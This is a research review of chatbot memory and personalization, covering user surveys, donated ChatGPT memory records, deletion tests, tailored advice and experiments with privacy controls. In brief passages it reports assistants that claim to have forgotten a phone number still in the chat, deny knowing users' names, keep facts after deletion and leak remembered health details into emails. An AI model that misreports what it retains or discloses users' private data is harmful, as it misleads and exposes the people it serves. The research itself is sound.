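Participants were more willing to give chatbots access to their chat history than to data they kept elsewhere. When the offer was more personalized replies, their average willingness was 63 out of 100 for chat history, 35 for search history, 21 for their device and 17 for email. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month instead raised the figure for email only to 25. The offers were hypothetical, and the researchers added these questions after registering their plan for the study. Still, the answers suggest that many people who accept memory of their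 chats would not want to give an assistant access to their email.

### When people want personalization

For *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in spring 2025 about how they wanted a chatbot to use information about them. The sample had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant saw 20 of 60 possible requests and decided whether the chatbot should automatically personalize its answer, using what it already knew or had inferred about them.

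Interest in personalized answers varied widely by task. Two-thirds wanted a personalized answer about what to make for dinner, and 63 percent wanted one about how to describe their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview. Only 21 percent wanted one for either of two questions about Python code. Averages by subject ranged from 30 percent for technology to 57 percent for travel, with legal questions at 31 percent and health at 41 percent.

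Participants also disagreed about when the chatbot should personalize its answers. Asked to write a rule for it, 22 percent told it not to personalize work topics, while 9 percent wanted personalization only for work. Others wrote instructions too vague to follow, such as asking for personalization wherever an answer needed to be unique. A single default for everyone would therefore be wrong for many users, and asking them to write their own rules wouldn't always help.

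Participants who wanted personalization could specify whether it should use their race, gender, age or something else. Women most often wanted their gender used for a request about a summer wedding outfit (56 percent), and men for one about the qualities to look for in a partner (44 percent). Black participants most often wanted their race used for a poem about identity and belonging (36 percent), and White participants for a request about a haircut (27 percent).

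Black participants wanted more personalization based on race, and women wanted more based on gender. Both groups worried more about stereotypes, but also about generic answers. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because turning personalization off means getting answers designed for someone else. All four groups were about equally likely to say they would enable personalization, so their choice of settings didn't reflect these differences in how they felt.

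In a second study, 800 people asked their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts the same 13 questions and sent back the answers. ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, although many wanted personalized answers about cuisine. It recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. Wang and colleagues conclude that chatbots usually personalize more than people want. But they counted any recommendation outside the five most common as personalized, and language models' answers vary even without information about the user, so that conclusion is less certain than the examples.

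### Controls for emotional conversations

In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. They identified nine kinds of security and privacy control across 87 chatbot apps and showed each participant four of them. Participants imagined discussing anxiety, depression or a relationship problem with a new chatbot, then rated how each control would change their willingness to use it, how protected they would feel, and how helpful they expected it to be.

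The table gives odds ratios comparing five controls with the ability to delete a conversation. For example, 0.25 means that the odds of a participant rating the control above any given point on the scale were a quarter of the odds for deletion. An asterisk marks a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

| Control | Willingness | Protection | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the account and all data | 1.07* | 1.11* | 0.74* |
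| Anonymous chat | 0.71* | 0.62 | 0.81* |
| Memory toggle | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93* |
| Opting out of model training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Local-only processing | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write that the lowest-ranked controls reduced willingness, but these controls did so only relative to deletion. The published estimates imply that, for a typical participant, local-only processing was still at least three times as likely to raise willingness as to lower it.

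Local-only processing strongly protects conversations from the provider, but many participants didn't understand it. One thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device, and another thought it made the chatbot faster. Some who did understand it expected a less capable chatbot. Many also worried about people close to them, such as a "snoopy spouse", reading their conversations. A spouse can still read a conversation that never leaves the phone, but deletion removes it, so preferring deletion can be sensible.

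Some participants hadn't considered that their data might be used for training until they saw the opt-out, and they doubted that opting out would stop it. Participants disagreed about the memory toggle. Many wanted continuity, and one compared using a chatbot without memory to meeting a new therapist every time, but others worried about how much it would know. "Anonymous chat" only let users keep a conversation out of their account history, which doesn't make them anonymous to the provider.

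About a third of participants said controls would let them be more honest, and about a third doubted the controls would work as promised. Forty people said both. If they trusted a control that didn't work as promised, they would reveal more without being protected.

These ratings don't measure what people would do with a working control while upset. Kwesi and colleagues defend the method partly by citing a review that found no significant difference between people's privacy intentions and their behavior online. Of their participants who were shown the option to delete a conversation, 46 percent said they had used it for emotional conversations, compared with 14 percent for the training opt-out and 4 percent for local-only processing. Few apps offer local-only processing, so the 4 percent figure may reflect availability more than preference.

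### Worry across the country

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. About six in ten have little or no confidence that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly. Pew's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* reports that 71 percent expect the growing use of AI to make their information less secure, while 3 percent expect it to make their information more secure. That question covered AI in general, so the answers are limited evidence of what people think of chatbot memory.

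Privacy worries seem to keep some people from using chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, asked the 51 percent of American adults who never use them about their reasons. Of these non-users, 54 percent, or more than a quarter of all American adults, said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason. This concern may not have been decisive, because people could give several reasons and 60 percent also named lack of interest as a major one. But any study that recruits only chatbot users, as Tran's and Kwesi's did, leaves out people who act on their privacy concerns by avoiding chatbots.

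DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, from June 2026, reports that a third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, while only 14 percent of respondents mostly or completely trust large AI companies to protect their data. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and so has an interest in these results, but the low trust is broadly consistent with Pew's findings.

### Why worried people still share

Researchers call the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behavior the privacy paradox. Wang and colleagues tested it by asking ChatGPT users to upload their saved memories. Among the 238 who had any, 21 percent agreed without extra payment and 44 percent agreed when offered an extra 40 cents. The memories included health histories, illegal drug use and details about friends' children. However, the recipients were academic researchers, the money may have made up for the effort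 of uploading, and more than half of those offered it still refused.

People might share personal information because they don't care about privacy, have given up on it, have no good alternative, or misunderstand what happens to their data, or because the benefits outweigh the risks.

Indifference could explain why some people changed their minds for 40 cents, but it can't be the general explanation, because many people avoid chatbots partly over privacy, refuse to hand over their memories even for payment, or delete past conversations. Resignation is harder to rule out. In Kwesi's study, 59 participants (about 17 percent) thought no control could really protect them. Someone who feels this way may leave every setting alone, as an indifferent person would, so researchers can tell the two apart only by asking.

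There is good evidence that users misunderstand memory. In Wang's study, 68 percent of the ChatGPT users hadn't known that the feature existed. Among those with saved memories, the figure was 55 percent. Asking ChatGPT wouldn't reliably have corrected them. When users had entered their names in its settings, it still denied knowing them 39 percent of the time.

Even after reviewing their saved memories, 91 percent of the ChatGPT users and 92 percent of the Gemini users said they would use the feature in future. At the end of the study, after seeing personalized answers, only 26 and 27 percent respectively wanted to keep personalization on. This suggests that seeing what personalization does affects people's willingness to use it more than knowing it exists. However, the study had no comparison group, and the drop may partly reflect its use of 13 questions that participants hadn't chosen,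 or the change from asking them about memory to asking about personalization as a whole.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults in which nearly all who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. That share may be too high, because people who found chatbots unhelpful may have stopped using them. The finding can explain why Ana would mention her blood pressure when asking about a medicine, but it doesn't show that she benefits from the assistant keeping that detail afterwards.

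The surveys provide the least evidence about whether users have alternatives. Only 19 percent of Kwesi's participants were receiving mental health care, but the researchers didn't establish whether the others wanted it or could get it. Worried people may keep using the same assistant because they are resigned, lack alternatives or benefit from it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to offer some users an equally capable assistant that kept no data, convince them that it kept none, and see who switched.

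## What records from real products show

Most of the ChatGPT users in Wang's survey didn't know it had a memory, so they couldn't describe what it had stored about them. Product records are better evidence because they show what the system stored. Outside researchers can't access those records directly, but users can request their own and share them.

### Donated records

European data protection law (the GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In data donation, volunteers request that copy and give it to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 ChatGPT users did this after the researchers explained the risks. They had to share their conversations but could withhold other data.

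Dash and colleagues studied memory in the records of 80 users from this collection. They searched the files for the confirmation that appears whenever ChatGPT's bio tool updates memory, then traced each one back to the text the model had sent to the tool and the user message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

Their keyword search detected requests behind only about 4 percent of entries, and these came from 25 users. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used a looser search in a larger study, covering 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. It added phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings, but still found no request behind 95 percent of entries. Both searches checked only the message just before each entry, so they would miss a user who had earlier told ChatGPT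 to keep track of everything.

### What the entries contained

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. It labeled 28 percent as containing personal data and 7 percent as containing data in the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. More than half of the users, 35 of 65, had at least one entry labeled as containing special-category data. Health was the most common subject.

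GPT-4o's labels are rough. Two of the researchers labeled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88 percent of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74 percent. The 28 percent figure is also surely too low under the GDPR, which counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data. That covers nearly every note in someone's account.

GPT-4o labeled 52 percent of entries as containing psychological content, and its labels for this category matched the researchers' 93 percent of the time. The category is broad. It includes an entry about a user's fear of failure in career decisions, but nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal.

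The finding that 84 percent of memories are grounded in what users said is weaker than it sounds. The figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, which includes earlier memories that ChatGPT wrote. A long history will contain most common words anyway. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the figure fell to 47 percent.

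The researchers also used GPT-4o to check whether each entry followed from the history, which is a better test. It rated 77 percent of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

All the donors had held at least 100 conversations and used ChatGPT for at least 90 days. Occasional users probably have fewer entries, so a smaller share of them would have a sensitive one.

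### Accurate but unwelcome

Checking an entry against the original conversation can show that it is accurate, but not whether it is appropriate to use in a later one. One entry in Dash's data recorded that marijuana helps the user slow down and not rush through tasks. Another recorded that the user relies on ChatGPT for advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Both users may have said exactly that, and might be glad for ChatGPT to consider it when they ask about their health, but they probably would not want it to shape a cover letter.

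An entry can also stop being true. Zaman and Hoque cite a memory that the user has a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever, which might describe a single week of illness. They argue that ChatGPT's memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits, and their examples support this. They also argue that it disproportionately keeps high-risk health details, but their counts don't support that claim. They rated about 3.6 percent of both conversations and memory entries as high-risk. Symptoms made up 16 percent of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4 percent of those in memory.

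### Attribution Shield

Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that would help users reveal less about themselves. A separate language model predicts what ChatGPT would save from a message, warns the user if that is sensitive, and suggests a less personal version. For example, it rewords "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" Ana could similarly ask whether a cold medicine is safe for people with high blood pressure and get much the same advice.

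The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated the new version less personal in 94 or 100 percent of cases, depending on how they had prepared the model. Two of the researchers judged that ChatGPT's reply stayed useful about nine times in ten.

However, the test didn't measure whether ChatGPT would still save a memory after the rewording. The Nirvana entry suggests that it sometimes would, because that user hadn't stated a preference either. The models behind the tool are also too large for most people's phones, so another company might have to run the tool and would then receive the original message. If the rewording did stop ChatGPT from saving a memory, Ana would lose the later warning about another medicine.

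### Newer memory designs

Both sets of donated records come from ChatGPT's older system of saved entries. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five products in June and July 2026, using two invented people instead of real records. They gave each persona 83 personal facts and mentioned the facts in ordinary chats on free accounts, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but kept the memory, asked the assistant about each fact directly, and compared what it revealed with what the product's memory page listed. Finally, they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

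| Product | Facts on the memory page | Facts revealed by direct questions | Answers that still revealed a fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 27% |
| Gemini | None | 30% | 0% |
| Microsoft Copilot | None | 35% | 24% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 13% |

On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the facts than the memory pages did. A user who carefully read ChatGPT's page would have missed many facts that ChatGPT could still use. Claude's page was much closer to complete.

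If deleted information can survive, some of what looks like hidden memory may be old chats that the products hadn't fully erased. The deletion results were also unstable. Full deletion lowered Copilot's rate only from 25 to 24 percent of answers with these chats, but from 33 to 2 percent with a second set that was worded differently. Jarin and colleagues gave the personas unusual details to make correct guesses unlikely, but whether someone drinks is still easier to guess than a surgery date.

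Even so, the results weaken the case for short retention, which depends on deletion working. Ana might delete the note about her blood pressure, see an empty memory page, and still find her blood pressure mentioned in a later letter.

The researchers also gave Gemini the ability to send emails. In 32 percent of their attempts, the email contained a remembered fact, sometimes about health, that nobody had mentioned in that conversation. The test shows that a real product can do what Ana's assistant did, but the researchers wrote the prompts to draw these facts out, so the 32 percent figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in normal use.

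### Different answers to the same question

Personalization is hard to notice because each user sees only one version of an answer. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared many versions of answers to 13 prompts. The study included personalized answers from users and answers the same models gave through a programming interface with no user information. The personalized answers seem to come from the same 800 people as those in *Personalization in Practice*, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

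Answers varied far more in users' own ChatGPT accounts than from the model without user information. When asked to recommend companies, the model without user information named Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent. In users' accounts, the figures were 35 and 37 percent. Answers also varied on questions with a correct answer. On one medical exam question, ChatGPT gave each of the four choices to at least one user.

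The whole difference can't be attributed to personalization, because a chat product also adds its own hidden instructions and settings. To separate these causes, the researchers added invented user profiles through the programming interface. Variety then rose at least as high as in the real accounts, so information about the user can produce a difference of this size.

### Inferred politics

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT tailors answers to political views that a user has only implied. Without naming a party, they gave one persona views typical of Republican voters on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, and gave another the opposite views. They supplied these views through memory or custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other subjects.

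Some answers differed in substance. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT told the Republican persona with custom instructions to secure the border and set term limits for Congress. It told the Democratic persona to reform elections and invest in clean energy. When asked how to improve the world, it suggested church programs to the Republican persona. Answers about recent science and the effects of climate change hardly differed.

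The evidence is limited because the researchers asked most questions only once per persona, and ChatGPT's answers vary from one request to the next. The same account got mostly different news stories when they asked on two different days. They also measured the share of distinct words that two answers had in common. The Republican persona's answers with memory overlapped slightly less with its own answers with custom instructions (0.23) than with the Democratic persona's answers with memory (0.24). The border and church recommendations are therefore better evidence of political tailoring than the word overlap.

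Creating the memories was surprisingly difficult. Repeating the statements ten times didn't make ChatGPT save any of them. It stored the Democratic persona's view on abortion after eight messages of discussion, but it hadn't stored the Republican persona's opposition to diversity programs after 20 messages, so the researchers had to tell it to remember that view. A user can't easily predict which remarks ChatGPT will keep.

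### Advice after someone says they are autistic

A much larger experiment shows how far one personal fact can shift advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) started with 12 stereotypes about autistic people and wrote everyday dilemmas related to each, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks or go home and rest. They then collected 345,000 responses from six models to prompts that did or didn't mention autism, and to prompts that stated a stereotypical trait or its opposite.

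Mentioning autism made the models' advice more cautious. On average, they were about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended this 74 percent of the time when the user was autistic and 16 percent otherwise. Models also more often advised people to avoid confrontation, stay home from a date, or stick with something familiar, but their advice about honesty hardly changed.

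All six models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. The researchers also put the disclosure in the prompt and didn't test memory. But a saved note would reach the model in much the same way, and it could affect advice months after the user had forgotten it.

Wohn and colleagues showed some of the results to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether the changes were bias or help. One participant was furious that a model discouraged asking out a romantic partner and thought such advice could do real damage, while another thought it made some sense. One appreciated cautious advice because it might prevent burnout, but another objected that it was "keeping you safe" but "not helping you be you."

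Some people judged the advice more favorably after reading the model's reasons. One had assumed the reasoning was condescending, then read that it took the person's comfort into account. These more favorable judgments aren't strong evidence that the advice was good, because a model can produce a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect what caused its answer.

Most participants would still tell an assistant that they were autistic, because they wanted advice that took it into account. One preferred to do this in a temporary chat because they didn't want to "lose the control over how my identity is used". Participants could judge the effect of disclosure because the researchers had shown them both versions of the advice. Someone using an assistant at home sees only the cautious version and may assume anyone would get the same advice.

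### How people judge the details that models pick

Personalization is easier to defend if it improves answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested whether it does by splitting the process into three steps: extracting facts about users from earlier conversations, choosing which facts matter for a new request, and using those facts to write a reply. They used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and hired people to judge each step.

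Extraction went wrong more often with real conversations than with the artificial ones that researchers usually rely on. The most common problem was overgeneralizing, which occurred in 54 percent of the doubtful cases. For example, a model concluded from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16 percent, the model confused the task with the person, for example by attributing to the user the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter. Monteiro's participants found the same kind of mistake in inferences from their own chats.

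Human judges considered about 20 percent of the facts relevant to a new request, while the models selected 40 to 60 percent. One model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. Each unnecessary fact is one more that the model could reveal or that could slant its reply. After training on the human judgments, the share of a small model's selections that people agreed with rose from 27 to 61 percent.

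Even when the models received only facts that most of the judges had considered relevant, the judges rated 55 percent of personalized replies equal to or worse than generic ones. Personalized replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than generic ones on average, but many replies used personal information without any benefit that the judges could see.

The three judges were strangers assessing replies meant for someone else, and they agreed with each other only moderately. The actual users might have valued details the judges thought pointless, or objected to some they thought useful.

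### What outside researchers can't see

A saved entry is evidence that ChatGPT stored a fact, but not that it used the fact in any particular reply. To find out whether the note about Ana's blood pressure made her letter more urgent, someone would have to repeat her request many times with and without the note, keeping the model, the hidden instructions and every other memory the same. A provider could do this, but outsiders can only approximate it with test accounts because they can't control which memories the product selects. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found no explanation in OpenAI's help pages of how ChatGPT chooses or combines information from past chats.

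Donated records may also become less useful for studying memory. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT had introduced a "Memory Summary" that hides individual entries by default. Users could switch back to the older list, but as far as the researchers could tell, exported files no longer contained the entries. They found no comparable memory records in their own exports from Claude or Gemini. Researchers can still use donated records to study other questions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, though the contents of the files differed by company.

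Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to explain how personalization works and to give researchers anonymized or artificial profiles that resemble those of real users. Researchers could then measure how such profiles generally change replies, without seeing anyone's private conversations. But they couldn't tell Ana why her letter came out as it did unless the provider had also recorded what the model received when writing it.

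## Experiments on disclosure, notices and memory controls

Product records show what an assistant stored about someone, but not what that person would have told an assistant with no memory. To find out, researchers can give some people an assistant that remembers them and others one that doesn't, then compare what the two groups disclose.

### Whether memory leads people to disclose more

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control version kept no information between sessions. The memory version received a growing summary of the person's earlier sessions. The survey version received a profile based on a questionnaire about the person's values,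 lifestyle and recent life events. Everyone had filled in the questionnaire, and nobody knew which version they were using.

A language model then counted how often people revealed an opinion, a feeling, an experience or a fact about themselves. The average was 3.34 disclosures with memory and 3.04 in the control condition, a difference of about 10 percent. The standardized effect was 0.25 (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). The difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.052).

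The change over time is somewhat better evidence. Disclosures rose by about 0.16 per session in the control condition and 0.25 in the memory condition, a significant difference (p = 0.011). But the standardized effect was only 0.08 per session, and the researchers treated the analysis as exploratory, so they didn't correct for multiple tests.

People in the memory condition did not rate their conversations as deeper or more intimate than the control group did. Ratings rose at a similar rate in every condition over the five days. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have shared more without perceiving it, and they call for research on how sensitive the disclosures were. A count of disclosures gives a favorite film the same weight as an affair. Memory also increased disclosure of opinions and personal experiences more than disclosure of facts such as age or occupation, so people may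 just have talked more freely about their relationships.

People rated both personalized versions as much more tailored to them than the control version, with effects of 0.67 for the memory version and 0.79 for the survey version. Neither version made people significantly more likely to regret sharing information or to find the chatbot creepy.

After five days of use, with or without personalization, people also agreed more strongly that it is acceptable to share intimate information with AI. Their agreement rose by an average of 0.74 points, more than it did for seeking advice, care or friendship from AI. The study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the rise can't be firmly attributed to chatbot use. If chatbot use did cause it, that would support Diamantis's worry that a practice can become normal just by continuing.

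### How one remembered detail draws out another

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) looked for a mechanism in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, mainly using simulated users. Claude Sonnet 5 played 300 users, each with 24 attributes (such as age, income and disability) from a real US census record. Each simulated user held 80 conversations with an assistant that could consult its memory and 80 with one that couldn't. In both conditions, the assistant's model summarized every conversation and later tried to infer the user's attributes from the summaries. The conditions differed only in whether the assistant could use the summaries during the conversations.

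Across four assistant models, the summaries revealed an average of 59 percent of the attributes with memory and 53 percent without it. Lucky guesses account for part of both figures because several attributes had only two or three possible values, so the difference matters more than the totals. Users revealed more with memory even though their conversations were shorter.

The two groups' opening messages were about equally revealing. After the assistant's first reply, users stated the value of an attribute in 18.5 percent of their messages with memory and 12.1 percent without. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session the assistant assumes the user works shifts, and the user agrees and adds another detail, which the system also records. Similarly, if the assistant offered Ana advice for someone who lives alone, she might reply that she has lived alone since her divorce.

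This could explain why people in the DeepMind experiment didn't rate their conversations as more intimate, since confirming a detail doesn't feel much like confiding. The explanation only partly fits, though, because the participants' additional disclosures were mostly opinions and experiences, while Kaneko and colleagues measured the kind of facts a census collects.

The simulated users couldn't easily avoid this process. Correcting a wrong guess meant disclosing the right answer, and an uncorrected guess often stayed in the record. Refusing to answer could also reveal information. After a user declined to discuss health insurance, the model's next guess was more likely to be "not covered", which made it right more often about uninsured users and wrong more often about insured ones.

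Kaneko and colleagues also ran a small pilot with eight people, who each held 30 conversations about matters in their own lives. The assistant's access to memory alternated between on and off every five conversations. Participants were told not to state any of eight attributes, including their age, occupation and marital status. The model still correctly inferred 31 attributes for the first time while memory was on, against 7 while it was off, and it inferred more with memory on for all eight people. For seven of them, it correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't recall stating. The researchers acknowledge that a sample of eight can indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

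The most effective remedy was to instruct the assistant not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. In tests with two of the models, this reduced the share of attributes revealed to about the level without memory, without making the replies less helpful. The instruction requires no action from the user, but the provider has to add it.

### When an agent speaks for its user

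Memory can also expose information to other people, as it did in Ana's letter. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 450 Americans used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat. The chat was either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip, and AI models played the colleagues or relatives. Participants first supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know.

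The experiment varied what information the agent could use and when it needed permission to send a message. Depending on the condition, the agent could use everything the participant had supplied, everything except the details marked as sensitive, or nothing. It also either asked for approval of every message, asked only when a detector flagged possibly sensitive content, or sent every message without asking. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the nine combinations.

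Among people who approved every message, withholding the sensitive details from the agent lowered privacy concern by 1.39 points compared with full access, and raised trust by 0.88 points and willingness to use the agent by 1.10. Giving the agent no personal information lowered concern more, by 2.07 points, but raised trust and willingness by similar amounts (0.97 each). So people mostly objected to the agent using what they had asked to keep private, rather than to its having any personal information.

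When the agent had full access, people were less concerned and more trusting if it asked only about flagged messages than if it asked about every one. They also felt more in control, even though they reviewed fewer messages. The researchers suggest that constant requests for approval tire people out. An agent that never asked did no better than one that always asked.

Among participants whose agent had full access, 68 percent recognized that it had revealed something sensitive if it asked only about flagged messages, compared with 62 percent if it asked about every message and 58 percent if it never asked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that selective requests helped people spot leaks, but with 50 people in each group, the gap between 68 and 62 percent is three people, too few to support that conclusion.

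The detector also missed about 16 percent of the sensitive disclosures. An agent that asks only about flagged messages sends these without asking, whereas someone who approves every message has a chance to notice them. The experiment measured people's feelings and their ability to recognize leaks, but it didn't establish which arrangement best kept sensitive information out of the chat.

### A warning before the message goes

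Some controls act before the assistant has received anything. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a notice panel added to a simulated ChatGPT. The participants were ten computer science students, apparently the same ten whose use of privacy settings the researchers reported separately.

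The panel appeared when a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, street address, social security number or date of birth. The student could replace each item with a label such as "[Phone number]", swap it for a fake, make it more general, or send it unchanged. The panel also offered shortcuts to the memory and training settings and a list of questions and answers about privacy.

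In the first session, without the panel, most students sent most of the sensitive details in their task materials. In the second, with the panel, they withheld or masked most of them. This evidence is more useful than a rating because it is about behavior. But the details were invented, and the panel session always came second, so practice may account for some of the change.

The researchers also asked the students about privacy before the sessions and again at least a week after them:

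| What students described | Before | At least a week after |
|---|---|---|
| Masking individual details | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Replacing a detail with a label | 2 | 9 |
| Replacing a detail with a fake | 1 | 7 |
| Turning off memory | 0 | 2 |

The students remembered what they had practiced, but their views of what makes information sensitive and why it needs protection changed little. Only two had opened the questions and answers, and only one had read any. Another survey within a day of the second session had asked what they thought of each part of the panel, which may have helped them remember it. The researchers didn't test whether the students still masked anything a week later.

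Three students also misunderstood the panel, initially thinking it had already masked the details it flagged. With real data, someone who made that mistake would send those details unmasked while believing they were protected. Two students found the repeated warnings tedious, especially when they didn't consider the flagged details sensitive.

The panel detected only identifying details, so it would not have flagged Ana's blood pressure. A broader version could flag it, but she had to mention her condition to find out whether the medicine was safe.

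### A standing rule about what to forget

People often want an assistant to use something now and forget it afterwards. *What should AI forget* draws on 179 incidents, reported by 146 Americans, in which they told an assistant something and later wished it would forget. Some had needed advice about a relationship, a legal problem or their sexual health. Others had said more than they intended while distressed, sleep-deprived or drunk.

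The researchers sorted the information into 15 categories, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Identity, records and beliefs:** personal identifiers, health, finances, legal and administrative proceedings, cultural and ethnic background, and ideological beliefs.
- **Intimacy and relationships:** the body and sexuality, romantic relationships, family and other close relations, and risky relationships with people such as friends or colleagues.
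- **Feelings and experiences:** emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, and traumatic or other adverse events.
- **Reputation:** career-sensitive information and stigmatized or taboo activities.

The same subject can be harmless or sensitive depending on the detail. Someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job. Claude's setting for sensitive topics covers health, race, religion, politics and gender identity, but its public documentation doesn't name emotional vulnerability, negative self-image or career problems.

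The survey included only people who had already wanted an assistant to forget something, so it can't be used to estimate how common that wish is. It also misses information that people didn't realize an assistant had kept.

The researchers used the categories to build Fence, a program that applies users' privacy choices automatically. All 15 categories are protected by default, and users can change which ones are. A language model checks each message for protected categories. If it finds one, Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory and, by default, deletes it from the user's history after 24 hours. Users can instead keep the conversation in their history but out of memory, or let it enter memory as usual. The assistant can still use the protected information during that conversation.

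Fifteen people tried an assistant with Fence and one that only let them inspect and delete memories afterwards. The version with Fence had the same deletion controls, so the study compared a rule plus deletion with deletion alone. Each person worked through a fictional situation based on something they had wanted an assistant to forget. They then rated both versions:

| Median rating | Deletion alone | Fence plus deletion |
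|---|---|---|
| Understanding of what the system remembers | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3, not a significant difference |

Twelve of the 15 people rated Fence easier to understand. But its setup screens explained how memory worked, and a banner showed users why Fence had protected a conversation. Those explanations might have helped even without the rule. The rating also measured only how well people thought they understood the system, not whether they were right.

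Only three people using the deletion-only version found the page for managing memories, although their task was to deal with information they didn't want remembered. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. One of the seven asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then tested whether it could repeat the number. The assistant claimed not to remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

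The study infers that Fence protected people without making the assistant less useful, because participants rated its capabilities highly. That inference is weak because they used Fence for only part of a one-hour session, so they never had to repeat, weeks later, something it had kept out of memory. One participant pointed out that a single sensitive remark could keep a long conversation full of unrelated material out of memory. A fictional character's trauma might also trigger the rule, even though the writer wanted the assistant to remember it.

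Fence also depends on recognizing the categories correctly. On 1,300 test messages, the model it used found 82 percent of the category matches that most of the researchers had identified, and 68 percent of the matches it reported were right. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94 percent, with similar precision. These figures measure agreement about categories, not whether users would have wanted the information protected. Fence sends messages to Google's Gemini to generate replies, so Google still receives information that Fence keeps out of memory.

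### Four moments of control

These studies tested controls at different moments, and they measured different things:

| When the user decides | What the user does | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Before speaking | Leaves out or masks a detail | Behavior with invented data and recall after a week (Hadi Nezhad and colleagues); how much the record revealed about simulated users (Kaneko and colleagues) |
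| At capture | Approves or rejects each memory | Opinions in interviews, with no experiment among these studies |
| By standing rule | Chooses categories in advance | Ratings of understanding, trust, usability and effort, with a separate test of the classifier (*What should AI forget*) |
| After storage | Finds and deletes a memory | The same ratings; Jarin and colleagues separately tested whether deletion worked |

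Withholding a detail protects it best, because the provider never receives it. But people have to recognize the risk while they are thinking about something else, and they may need to disclose the detail to get help. Masking obvious details also leaves clues. When Kaneko and colleagues blocked every message in which a simulated user stated or confirmed an attribute, the record still revealed 54 percent of the attributes, down from 59 percent. Blocking clues as well lowered this to 48 percent but removed most of the quality improvement from memory.

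If a user decides about a memory when the assistant captures it, she at least knows what she has said. She still doesn't know how the assistant might use it, which is partly why some of Taheri's interviewees declined a control on every message. Asking her at capture would also add a decision to conversations in which many memories are trivial.

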